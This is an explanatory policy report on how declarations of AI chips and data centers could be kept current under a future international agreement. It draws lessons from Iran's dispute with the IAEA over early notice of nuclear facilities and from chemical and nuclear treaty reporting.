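# Keeping AI compute declarations current: periodic updates, transfer notices and early notice of new data centers

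## What declarations of AI computing capacity are and why they go out of date

In a declaration of AI computing capacity, a state formally tells other states or an international verification body what AI chips and data centers it has and where they are. Arms control treaties have long relied on similar declarations for missiles, chemicals and nuclear material. Researchers who study possible agreements on AI want to use them for computing hardware because the largest AI models need a great deal of it and inspectors can count it on site. No agreement in force in December 2026 requires states to declare their AI computing capacity.

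Declarations of hardware go out of date quickly. Chips arrive in batches, break down and change owners, and a new site can open within months. A list that was accurate when a government signed it can be wrong by tens of thousands of chips before the next list is due.

### Chips, clusters and power

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. One example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Analysts often express the computing capacity of other chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one H100. A cluster is a set of chips connected by a fast network so they can work on one task together. An AI data center is the building or campus that houses one or more clusters and their power supply and cooling.

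An H100 alone draws up to about 700 watts. Its share of the server around it, the network and the cooling brings the total to roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so for 100,000 of them:

100,000 × 1.3 kW = 130,000 kW = 130 MW

A data center that draws 130 MW needs substations and cooling plant, which are hard to hide from a satellite. But estimating a site's chips from its power supply is less reliable than estimating its power demand from its chips. A site with a 130 MW connection might hold 100,000 H100s, a smaller number of newer chips that each draw more power and do more work, or only 20,000 chips, with the rest yet to be installed. Power sets a rough ceiling on what a building can contain, but an outsider needs a count to know what is actually there.

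### What a declaration is for

A useful declaration would give each site's location, owner, operator and power capacity. It would also include a register, which is an itemised list of the chips with their type, quantity, location and identifiers such as serial numbers. The declaration is meant to give inspectors and intelligence services specific claims to check.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite imagery and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. They think unilateral methods can show the broad shape of another state's investment in computing and power, but cannot reliably show what its computers are doing. A declaration is a cooperative method, but its value depends partly on unilateral ones. If a state declares 40 sites and a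 satellite finds a 41st, the other parties can ask why that site was not declared, a discrepancy the satellite image alone would not reveal.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared (self-reported) uses of computing follow the rules. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, which requires a verifier to account for all use of the known data centers and to establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. Registers and site lists matter most to the second task, because a verifier can account for the known data centers only with an up-to-date list of them.

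Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a verifier might check declared chips. The verifier first locates the chips at a starting date, either from the state's own report and a physical inspection or by monitoring the factories that make them. Inspectors count the chips at each site and install cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips do not leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because training can be spread over many sites that act as one, covert sites may be hard to detect, chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate, and few companies make them. They would still monitor both chips and data centers.

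The count is then used in a calculation that they call compute accounting. An operator records what its chips have been doing, the verifier checks the records, and the operator tries to show that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left over for a forbidden training run. This argument fails if the register is missing chips. Ten thousand unlisted chips running for 90 days supply 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million unaccounted-for chip-hours. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months, so this gap is as large as the activity the verifier is looking for.

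Leaving small sites out of the register may not be safe, though it would make the register easier to maintain. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together, and Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that training across scattered sites will lose little efficiency. On that assumption, an agreement has to cover many modest data centers, and more sites mean more changes to report.

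*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes continuous monitoring, rather than declarations, as the main layer of verification for a future AI treaty. Drawing on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, it recommends monitoring power-grid data, chip export data and cloud computing usage patterns, and keeping on-site inspection for anomalies. Such data would reveal many changes sooner than a yearly declaration. But identifying an anomaly at a particular building requires knowing what to expect there, and the owner's declaration is the obvious source of that information.

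### Three ways of keeping a declaration current

A state's first full declaration is its baseline declaration. Every later message amends it and takes one of three forms. A periodic update is a fresh or corrected declaration due at fixed intervals, such as every year or every 90 days. An event-driven notification is due within a set time after a specified change. Advance notice is due before a planned event, such as a shipment or the construction of a site. For the last two, the agreement must define a trigger, which is the event or size threshold that creates the duty to notify.

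Eastbank is a hypothetical data center in a state that has already made its baseline declaration. In January of year 1, its owner decides to build the 130 MW site for 100,000 H100s. Under a strict advance notice rule, the state reports the decision at once, with the location, planned power and expected opening date. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar rule for nuclear plants, though Iran has disputed it. A weaker rule might not require a report until the building is finished, so inspectors could not use the construction period to prepare.

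The building is ready early in year 2, and 20,000 chips arrive on the first day of each month from March to July. Each delivery can trigger an event-driven notification, and the next periodic update corrects the register to include them all. The declaration's lag behind the actual number of chips depends on which of these duties the agreement contains. The table assumes that the state reports as late as the agreement allows.

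| Rule in force | Most chips on site but undeclared at one time | Undeclared chip-hours during the build-up |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly update, due 31 December | 100,000 | 585 million |
| Quarterly update, due on the last day of each quarter | 60,000 | 144 million |
| Notification within 14 days of each delivery | 20,000 | 34 million |

The state follows the rules in all three rows. Even so, under the yearly rule its register can show the Eastbank hall as empty for ten months after the first chips arrive. In practice the gap would be somewhat longer, because officials need time to compile a declaration after the date it describes. Advance notice of each shipment could in principle eliminate the gap, as long as the shipments arrive as planned.

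Once Eastbank is running, the changes are smaller. A few hundred chips fail each month and technicians replace them. Reporting each failure separately would overwhelm the verification body, so a sensible agreement sets the threshold for separate notices above that level and leaves failures to the periodic update. In year 4, the owner sells 15,000 chips to a company abroad. This is a transfer, which means a change in the location, owner or controller of a declared item. It may require advance notice before the chips leave and a notification from each state when they arrive. If only the seller reports the sale, the chips are removed from one register but never added to another.

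In year 7 the owner retires the remaining chips. The state notifies the verification body that they have left service, and the next periodic update removes them from the register. Inspectors will want to know where the chips went, because an old chip in a warehouse still works, and a state that can delete chips from its register just by calling them retired could easily build up a hidden stock.

Eastbank makes a case for using all three forms together. Advance notice gives inspectors time, notifications catch large changes soon after they happen, and periodic updates pick up small changes and whatever the other two missed. However, frequent reports require staff and produce more clerical errors. An advance notice can also go out of date if the owner shrinks or cancels the project. Governments may object to the detail, since a running record of which site is growing, and how fast, reveals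 more than a yearly total. Harack and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and armed forces to use AI for secret work, and they describe a trade-off in which the openness that demonstrates compliance also makes a state feel less secure.

The definitions in an agreement can go out of date too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, still largely hold, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. If an agreement defines AI chips by a list of models, a state could keep its register up to date and still omit its most powerful hardware, because that hardware did not exist when negotiators wrote the list.

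### Stale declarations and false ones

A declaration is stale if it was true when the state made it but no longer matches the facts, and false if it was untrue from the start, whether through deceit or a clerical mistake. Some staleness is normal under any schedule, and it becomes a breach only when the state misses a deadline for reporting the change. A false declaration is a breach as soon as the state submits it, and a deliberate one suggests that the state has something to hide.

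An inspector may be unable to tell an outdated declaration from a false one. Suppose an inspector visits Eastbank on 20 June of year 2 and counts 80,000 chips. Under the yearly rule, the latest declaration dates from 31 December and lists none. All the chips may have arrived in the 171 days since, in which case the state has done nothing wrong. Or 10,000 of them may already have been there in December, and the declaration was false. A count of 80,000 is about equally likely in both cases (a likelihood ratio close to one), so the inspector cannot use it to tell which happened.

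Distinguishing the two would require evidence about dates, such as delivery papers, past electricity readings, old satellite images and logs from the chips themselves. The operator holds much of this evidence and has a reason to alter it if the declaration is false. A shorter deadline reduces the need for such evidence. Under the 14-day rule, notifications for all four deliveries were due by 15 June, so a register that lists only 60,000 chips on 20 June is either overdue or false. The inspector still cannot be sure which, but the state owes an explanation either way.

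Infrequent updates also let a state conceal chips without making a false declaration. Suppose one site, Eastbank, reports on the last day of March, June, September and December, and another, Westbank, reports one month later each time. The owner keeps 10,000 chips at Westbank on Eastbank's reporting dates and at Eastbank on Westbank's. Every declaration is true when the state makes it, but none includes those chips. A common reporting date for all sites prevents most of this concealment. Transfer notices cover the remaining cases, including chips in transit on the reporting date.

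### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The detailed proposals for AI declarations come from researchers, including a 2025 draft agreement with 90-day registers and 14-day transfer notices. Governments have discussed AI in much more general terms. US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the 2026 talks, called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that the statement was not a formal agreement, and neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's.

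*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue around their Beijing summit in May 2026, and that the first session had taken place by 24 September. By 26 September, both governments had announced a further exchange for November and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), describe exchanging views on risks and benefits. The incident channel is the closest they come to a notification system, but it concerns things that go wrong, with no mention of what either country owns or is building.

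Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the official Chinese account had a single line on the subject. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement does not give either country a reason to count the other's chips.

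MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practice for now, with no bargaining over limits or discussion of export controls. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who thinks the talks should aim at agreements that constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. Declarations would be useful mainly for the kind of agreement McGuire wants, because it would contain limits to verify.

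Declarations of AI computing capacity would be hard to separate from export controls. A complete register of the AI chips in China would show the US government which restricted chips had arrived despite its rules, and the Chinese government would know this before agreeing to compile one. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

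## Iran and the IAEA rule on early notice of new nuclear plants

Under the IAEA's rule on early notice, a state without nuclear weapons that has accepted the rule must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran accepted the rule in 2003, announced in 2007 that it was suspending its application, later resumed applying it, and stopped again in 2021. The IAEA maintains that Iran never had the power to suspend the rule. Much of the dispute concerns points that the legal texts left out or worded vaguely, and an AI agreement could address most of them in a few sentences.

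### Article 42 and the two versions of Code 3.1

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), each state without nuclear weapons concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which lets the agency verify that the state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran's parliament, the Majlis, ratified its agreement before it entered into force on 15 May 1974. Safeguards agreements contain general duties. The details, including deadlines, are in a longer set of documents called the Subsidiary Arrangements, which the government and the IAEA agree on without a parliamentary vote.

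Iran's agreement with the IAEA includes a general duty to supply design information, a description of each nuclear facility, including its purpose, capacity, layout and location, that the IAEA uses to plan inspections. Article 42 requires Iran to provide this information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility, but gives no number of days. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the deadline. This code is the entry on facilities in the IAEA's standard list of what a state must report, set out in *Subsidiary Arrangement Code 1-9* (2017).

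The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), a report by Director General Rafael Grossi to the agency's governing board, summarises both versions of the code. Under the original version, a state normally had to give notice of a new plant at least 180 days before the first planned delivery of nuclear material. The state itself chooses the delivery date, and the deadline falls very late in construction. If a government approves a reactor in January 2030 and plans to load it with fuel in January 2037, the original code requires nothing until July 2036, when the building is almost finished.

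The Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the IAEA, decided in 1992 to change the code. Six months had proved too short for the IAEA to plan and prepare its safeguards, according to *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009). Inspectors have to decide where to put cameras and seals and where to measure material, which is easier before the walls are up. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) adds that early visits help ensure that nobody builds in a diversion pathway, a route by which material could leave the plant unrecorded.

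Under the modified Code 3.1, the first design information is due when the state decides to build a facility or to authorise its construction, whichever happens earlier. The first submission can be preliminary. Fuller versions follow as the design develops, early in the phases of project definition, preliminary design, construction and commissioning. For the reactor in the example, the IAEA would learn of the project in January 2030, six and a half years sooner, and would then receive a series of corrections tied to the progress of the work. (The yearly updates that many states make under the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement, follow the calendar instead.)

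The Board's decision did not by itself change any state's Subsidiary Arrangements. The IAEA had to ask each government to accept the new text in an exchange of letters, and Iran took eleven years to do so. Acton reports that by 2009 every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had accepted the text.

### From acceptance in 2003 to the halt in 2021

Iran agreed to the modified code in a letter of 26 February 2003, shortly after the discovery of a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, to a few per cent for most power reactors or to about 90 per cent for weapons. The IAEA had an obvious reason to ask for a rule that would have exposed such a plant at the planning stage.

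In 2006 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities, and the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). On 29 March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to return to the 180-day version of the rule. The Director General objected in a letter the next day.

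The change of version affected two projects. At Arak, Iran was building a heavy-water research reactor, the IR-40, with large shielded rooms suitable for extracting plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). Iran had already given the IAEA some design information on the reactor but now withheld updates, and in April 2007 it argued that inspectors had no reason to visit so early in construction. Iranian officials had also publicly announced a power plant at Darkhovin, but from December 2007 Iran refused to supply design information for it.

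The third case was more alarming because no official had announced the plant before Iran disclosed it to the IAEA in a letter in September 2009. It was Iran's second enrichment plant, near Qom, and is now known as Fordow. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called it "perfectly legal". His claim was defensible under the 180-day version of the rule if Iran did not plan to bring in nuclear material within the next six months, but under the modified version the report had been overdue since Iran decided to build the plant.

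The date of that decision therefore mattered. The United States claimed that construction had begun before March 2007, when Iran still accepted the modified code. Acton argued that this would be a clear breach of Iran's obligations, and that Iran had breached them even if the claim was wrong, because its suspension of the code was invalid. The IAEA's Director General confirmed on 30 September that Iran had violated its obligations.

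Iran stopped implementing the rule on 23 February 2021, according to Grossi's June 2026 report, so it must have resumed it at some point before then. It probably did so because of the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began provisionally applying the Additional Protocol on 16 January 2016 and abandoned its nuclear commitments under the deal also on 23 February 2021. The United States had left the deal in 2018. Iran thus seems to have treated early notice as a concession under the deal that it could withdraw when the deal failed, while the IAEA considered it a standing duty dating from 2003.

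### Whether Iran could suspend the rule

Iran justified its 2007 decision by pointing out that its parliament had not ratified the modified code. Acton finds this absurd. Iran never asked parliament to ratify the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and it had regularly changed them since then without a vote, for instance to accept better safeguards at Natanz as that plant grew. Iran's argument would also invalidate the 180-day deadline it went back to, because parliament had not ratified that version either.

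General treaty law gives Iran little support. A state may not use its internal law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, unless its consent manifestly violated a fundamental internal rule about who may conclude treaties. Governments usually change their Subsidiary Arrangements by exchanging letters, so the form of Iran's 2003 letter would not have alerted the IAEA to a defect in its consent.

The IAEA based its own case on Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, which requires both sides to consent to changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements. In May 2007 it concluded that Iran could not modify them alone and that the agreement contained no mechanism for suspending them. Indefinite suspension would release a government from a duty just as an amendment could.

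The legal scholar Dan Joyner made a different argument, which does not depend on ratification. As Persbo (2010) summarises it in *Acton vs Joyner*, Subsidiary Arrangements may have no legal force at all. If so, the code had never bound Iran, and Iran did not need a right to suspend it. Joyner shared the concern about Iran's behaviour and accepted that his reading would have worrying consequences for safeguards generally.

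Persbo concedes that safeguards agreements do not expressly state the legal force of the Subsidiary Arrangements. But he notes that the standard agreement refers to them throughout, lets the parties change them without amending the agreement, and provides for their entry into force. A date of entry into force would be odd for a document with no legal effect. Even so, he considers it debatable whether Iran kept its agreement with the IAEA.

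Ford (2012) makes a fuller argument from the structure of the agreement. He lists eight articles, including Article 42, that direct the parties to procedures in the Subsidiary Arrangements, and notes that under Article 60 those arrangements can even override the agreement's own text. They contain most of the operational detail of safeguards, so if compliance with them were optional, any government could rewrite the procedures at its own plants. This is strong evidence that the drafters meant the arrangements to be binding, but it is still an inference, which one explicit sentence in the agreement would have made unnecessary.

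If the code was binding, Iran breached it, but the IAEA's Legal Adviser was more cautious than Iran's critics about how serious the breach was. In March 2009 the Legal Adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct over Arak and Darkhovin was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, which neither party could suspend alone. But the Legal Adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that supplying information on the old timetable was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. Article 42 of the agreement is broadly worded, and for some 22 years before 1992 the IAEA had accepted the 180-day version of the code as satisfying it. The IAEA therefore could not easily argue that the same timetable now violated Article 42.

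The Legal Adviser also said that many other states had no comparable duty. More than 60 had an older type of small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little nuclear material, and 27 NPT parties had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. This point is weaker because Iran, unlike those states, had accepted the modified code.

The distinction between the two kinds of breach matters because they can have different consequences. Ford counts each refusal to provide timely information as a safeguards violation, and he reads the IAEA's statute as obliging the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The Legal Adviser took the view that "non-compliance" has no special definition and does not compel the Board to do anything, so the Board may fit its response to the circumstances. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not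 report it to the Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. The ground was Iran's failure to cooperate over uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Code 3.1 has been an additional complaint in these proceedings, not the basis for them.

The IAEA has since used firmer language. Grossi's June 2026 report describes Iran's failure to apply modified Code 3.1 as contrary to the safeguards agreement and does not mention the Legal Adviser's doubts again. In a resolution on 10 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the Board stressed that the agreement "cannot be unilaterally amended or suspended" and that the modified code is a legal obligation. The resolution passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. In September, the EU (2026) took the same position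 on suspension.

Iran's duty may also come from Security Council resolution 1929, which in 2010 required Iran to apply the modified code. That resolution lapsed under the 2015 deal. The Board considers that it has applied again since 28 September 2025, after the procedure known as snapback restored the earlier resolutions, but Iran regards the procedure as null and void.

The IAEA has a much stronger argument than Iran on whether Iran could suspend the rule on its own. Iran had agreed to the text in the usual way, and Article 39 allows changes only by consent. It is less clear whether a late notice also breaches the safeguards agreement itself, because the IAEA's 2009 opinion and its 2026 report are hard to reconcile.

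### The right to verify design information

The IAEA checks design information in two steps. Inspectors first study the documents, which they can do in an office. This step is called design information examination. They then visit the site and compare the building with the documents. This second step, design information verification, continues throughout the life of a facility.

Iran argued in April 2007 that its return to the 180-day version of Code 3.1 removed the justification for visiting the Arak reactor. The IAEA's Legal Adviser rejected this. Code 3.1 sets when a state must hand over design information, but the IAEA's right to verify that information comes from Article 48 of the safeguards agreement. That right does not depend on how far construction has advanced or whether nuclear material is present. Iran had already supplied information on the reactor, so the IAEA was entitled to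 check it, and Iran's refusal of access was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself.

As a result, the conduct that leaves inspectors worse off counts as the lesser breach. At Arak, Iran had declared a reactor and then kept inspectors away, which the Legal Adviser called a breach of the main agreement. At Darkhovin, Iran had made no formal declaration at all, and the Legal Adviser found only a breach of the Subsidiary Arrangements. But without a declaration, inspectors have no documents to compare with the building, and their right of verification is continuous only once the state has supplied something to verify. Grossi reported in June 2026 that the lack of early design information significantly obstructs the IAEA's ability to verify new facilities.

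Arak also shows how late a report could come under the original 180-day version. The reactor, now called Khondab, was still under construction and had no nuclear material in June 2025, when military attacks damaged it. Under that version, a report might still not have been due eighteen years after Iran's letter.

### New reactors and the Isfahan plant

Iran has continued to announce reactors publicly without sending designs to the IAEA. In June 2023 the website of its atomic energy organisation indicated that Iran had chosen locations for new power reactors and a research reactor. That November Mohammad Eslami, the organisation's head, said excavation for the main building of the IR-360 reactor would take place "in the coming days". The website also reported that construction had started on a group of power plants named Iran Hormoz. By June 2026 the IAEA had received no early design information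 for any of the new reactors. Grossi said that, of the states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran was not applying the modified code.

Iran's refusal is partial. The Karun power plant at Darkhovin is now on its list of 22 declared facilities, although by late February 2026 it was the only undamaged one that inspectors had not visited since June 2025. In June 2026 the IAEA carried out an inspection at Bushehr, where Iran has one reactor in operation, and examined updated design questionnaires for all three declared units. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States nevertheless complained in September that Iran was still developing new facilities while ignoring the code (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

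The most serious case is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, the same day the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The IAEA asked for immediate access and Iran agreed, so inspectors planned to examine the design and visit the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. By the end of the month, it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026) gives this chronology.

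The visit had still not taken place in November 2026. In a confidential report dated 13 November, the IAEA told its member states that it did not know the plant's exact location, its condition or whether it held nuclear material. The agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design plans, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in a tunnel network at Isfahan. Grossi had said in March that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was probably in the same tunnels.

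The table compares the facilities under each version of the code. A breach here means a breach of the Subsidiary Arrangements.

| Facility | How the IAEA learned of it | Under the modified code | Under the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkhovin power plant, 2007 | Public statements by officials | Breach | No breach unless nuclear material was due within 180 days |
| Enrichment plant near Qom, 2009 | Letter from Iran | Breach | No breach unless nuclear material was due within 180 days |
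| Reactors announced in 2023 | Official website and statements | Breach once Iran had decided to build | Probably no breach yet |
| Isfahan enrichment plant, 2025 | Notification from Iran | Breach if Iran decided to build before 12 June, as it almost certainly did | Impossible to tell without knowing whether material is inside |

The Isfahan notification was probably late, but its lack of detail mattered more. Iran told the IAEA that a plant existed but gave no usable location, and inspectors expected to learn the rest on a visit within a day. When the visit did not take place, the IAEA had no coordinates to look up on a satellite image and no drawings to study in Vienna.

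Iran's older declarations are out of date too. Using information up to 12 June 2025, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by November 2026 it had not verified this stock for seventeen months. Iran has also not sent the special reports on the bombed facilities that its safeguards agreement requires "without delay" after such an event.

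### Iran's reasons for refusing access

Iran's first reason was a new domestic law, which President Masoud Pezeshkian signed on 2 July 2025. The law suspended cooperation with the IAEA until the country's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. As in 2007, the government relied on its parliament's position to stop meeting an international obligation. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

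Iran then tried to negotiate different terms. In August 2025 it proposed that the IAEA request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. For damaged sites, it offered a report within a month of completing the new arrangement, followed by further talks about access. The two sides agreed on procedures in Cairo on 9 September. On 20 November the Board passed another resolution demanding information and access, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. In the resolution, the Board also insisted that Iran apply modified Code 3.1 (IAEA, 2025).

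Since then Iran has mostly given security as its reason. On 2 February 2026 it wrote to the IAEA that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for further cooperation. Grossi answered that cooperation could not depend on removing perceived threats. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Eslami demanded an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). In September Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was materially impossible.

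Pezeshkian told an American broadcaster on 24 September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Two months later a senior lawmaker called the request to inspect the bombed sites "entirely unreasonable" and without legal basis, according to *Tehran rejects IAEA’s ‘entirely unreasonable’ inspection of bombed nuclear sites* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

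Parts of Iran's argument deserve to be taken seriously. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and Grossi has repeatedly cited resolutions by its member states that treat attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities as violations of international law. A government at war also has good reason to withhold the exact location of a surviving plant. Iran was attacked the day after it gave assurances about access to Isfahan, though there is no evidence that the declaration affected the timing.

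The danger to inspectors does not fully explain Iran's objection. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan design documents in Tehran, at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation, so nobody would have had to enter a damaged tunnel. The EU also told the Board in September, citing the IAEA, that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to all the facilities. Iran's remaining objection must be to disclosing the information at all, or to disclosing it without getting anything in return.

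### Drafting an early-notice rule for data centers

An AI agreement would probably also have two layers, with general duties in the treaty and technical details in an annex. Negotiators could then revise thresholds and forms as hardware changes, just as the Board replaced a poor deadline in 1992 without reopening any safeguards agreements. But the essential duty, to give notice when the decision to build is made, should be in the treaty itself, because a phrase like "as early as possible" could cover both a report at the planning stage and one six months before opening.

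The treaty should also state that the annex is binding and that a breach of the annex is a breach of the treaty. That would answer both Joyner's objection and the Legal Adviser's hesitation. To address Iran's ratification argument, the treaty should require each party, on joining, to confirm that later changes to the annex need no new vote at home, or to specify which changes do. A government that needs its legislature's approval would then have to obtain it before the new rule took effect, and could not first raise the problem four years later.

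The agreement could keep the notice duty in force during any dispute and allow its suspension only if all parties, or the verification body, agree. The duty should not be a concession in a wider bargain. If early notice of data centers were part of a deal on export controls, for example, the notices might well stop when that deal collapsed, as they did in Iran in 2021. The parties would then lose this information when trust between them was low.

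War is harder to plan for. A sensible clause might let a state postpone physical inspections while a site is unsafe but still require written reports. Iran's conduct suggests that a threatened state would still withhold the locations of its sites, and AI data centers could become military targets too. Requiring the location in the first notice would help somewhat, because the verification body would have it before any crisis began. But a state that already fears attack may be less willing to sign an agreement with this requirement.

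The rule also needs a means of enforcement. Iran's critics could at least take the matter to the Security Council, although Russia and China opposed the 2026 referral and were unlikely to let the Council act on it. The United States and China, the two most important parties to any AI agreement, both have vetoes there, so either could block action against itself. An agreement between them would need its own consequences for a late notice, such as an automatic right to inspect the site.

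The right to visit a building site should not depend on the state having filed any documents. Article 48 gave the IAEA a firm legal basis for visiting Arak because Iran had already described the reactor. For data centers, the right could apply to any building site that meets the agreement's definition, reported or not. Otherwise a state that reports nothing would have more legal protection than one that reports a site and then stops cooperating.

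The phrase "decision to build" needs the most careful definition. The Legal Adviser treated public statements by Iranian officials as proof that Iran had decided to build at Darkhovin. In 2023 Iran chose locations and then talked of excavation, and it is debatable which of these marked the decision. At Qom, outsiders had no announcement to rely on and could only argue about when construction had started. A government can decide in private, and a verification body will usually be unable to prove when it did. The agreement therefore needs to list visible events that count as a decision if no earlier one has been found.

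Companies build most data centers, a complication that rarely arises in Iran's case. The modified code partly allows for this by covering decisions to authorise construction as well as decisions to construct. But a company may commit to a project months before it applies for a permit, and a government cannot report a plan it doesn't know about. Each party would need a domestic law requiring companies to tell it about their plans early enough for it to meet the international deadline.

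The speed of construction also affects how much notice inspectors get. At the hypothetical Eastbank site, notice at the owner's decision would give inspectors more than a year before the first chips arrive in March of year 2. A rule copied from the original Code 3.1, with chips in place of nuclear material, would give them 180 days, starting in early September. But if a site went from decision to first delivery in five months, the 180-day deadline would pass before the owner had made the decision, and the owner could comply only by delaying the chips. Under the modified code, which requires notice at the decision, the same owner could report on time, and inspectors would have at most five months.

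## Routine updates under the chemical, biological and nuclear agreements

For sites that are already running, the main arms control agreements require reports at the same times every year, and many arrive late. About a quarter of the states that filed under the Chemical Weapons Convention for 2024 missed the deadline, and under the IAEA's Additional Protocol the share of states with late or missing declarations stayed above 30 per cent for seven consecutive years. Most of these states have little to declare, and the United States and China have filed their recent chemical declarations on time. But even if every state filed on time, yearly reports would be too infrequent to track the number of chips at a growing data center.

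### What states report and when

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities. Member states send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

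For Schedules 2 and 3, whether a state must declare a plant depends on quantity. The Schedule 3 threshold is 30 tonnes of a chemical in a year. The Schedule 2 threshold is 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). A state must declare a Schedule 2 plant that passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or is expected to pass it in the next year, so a plant cannot drop off the list by pausing production for a year.

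Each state must then make two kinds of yearly declaration. The first covers past activity and is due within 90 days after the end of the year. The second covers planned activity and is due at least 90 days before the year begins for Schedule 1 production, and at least 60 days before for Schedule 2 and 3 plants. The Convention also lets a state add an activity later if it declares the addition at least five days in advance, as the treaty text on acts.co.za, a South African legal site, provides for Schedule 3. New Schedule 1 facilities need separate notice before they start operating.

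The OPCW learns of production much earlier because states declare their plans in advance. Without these plans, it might not learn of a chemical made in January 2026 until the declaration due on 31 March 2027, almost 15 months later. With them, it should have known by November 2025 that the production was planned. Inspectors can also check the plan against the later declaration. If a plant planned to make 500 tonnes and later reports 200, they can ask what changed.

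States send the IAEA two main sets of routine reports. Accounting reports under the safeguards agreement record changes in a state's nuclear material, and states with active nuclear industries send them throughout the year. In 2012, Brazil sent more than 180 accounting reports, 18 per cent of its total, over forty days late, according to Goldschmidt's *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2013). Brazil therefore owed about 1,000 reports that year, while Syria owed two. The Additional Protocol adds yearly updates on matters such as nuclear sites, research and fuel-cycle plans, and requires more frequent reports on exports of certain equipment.

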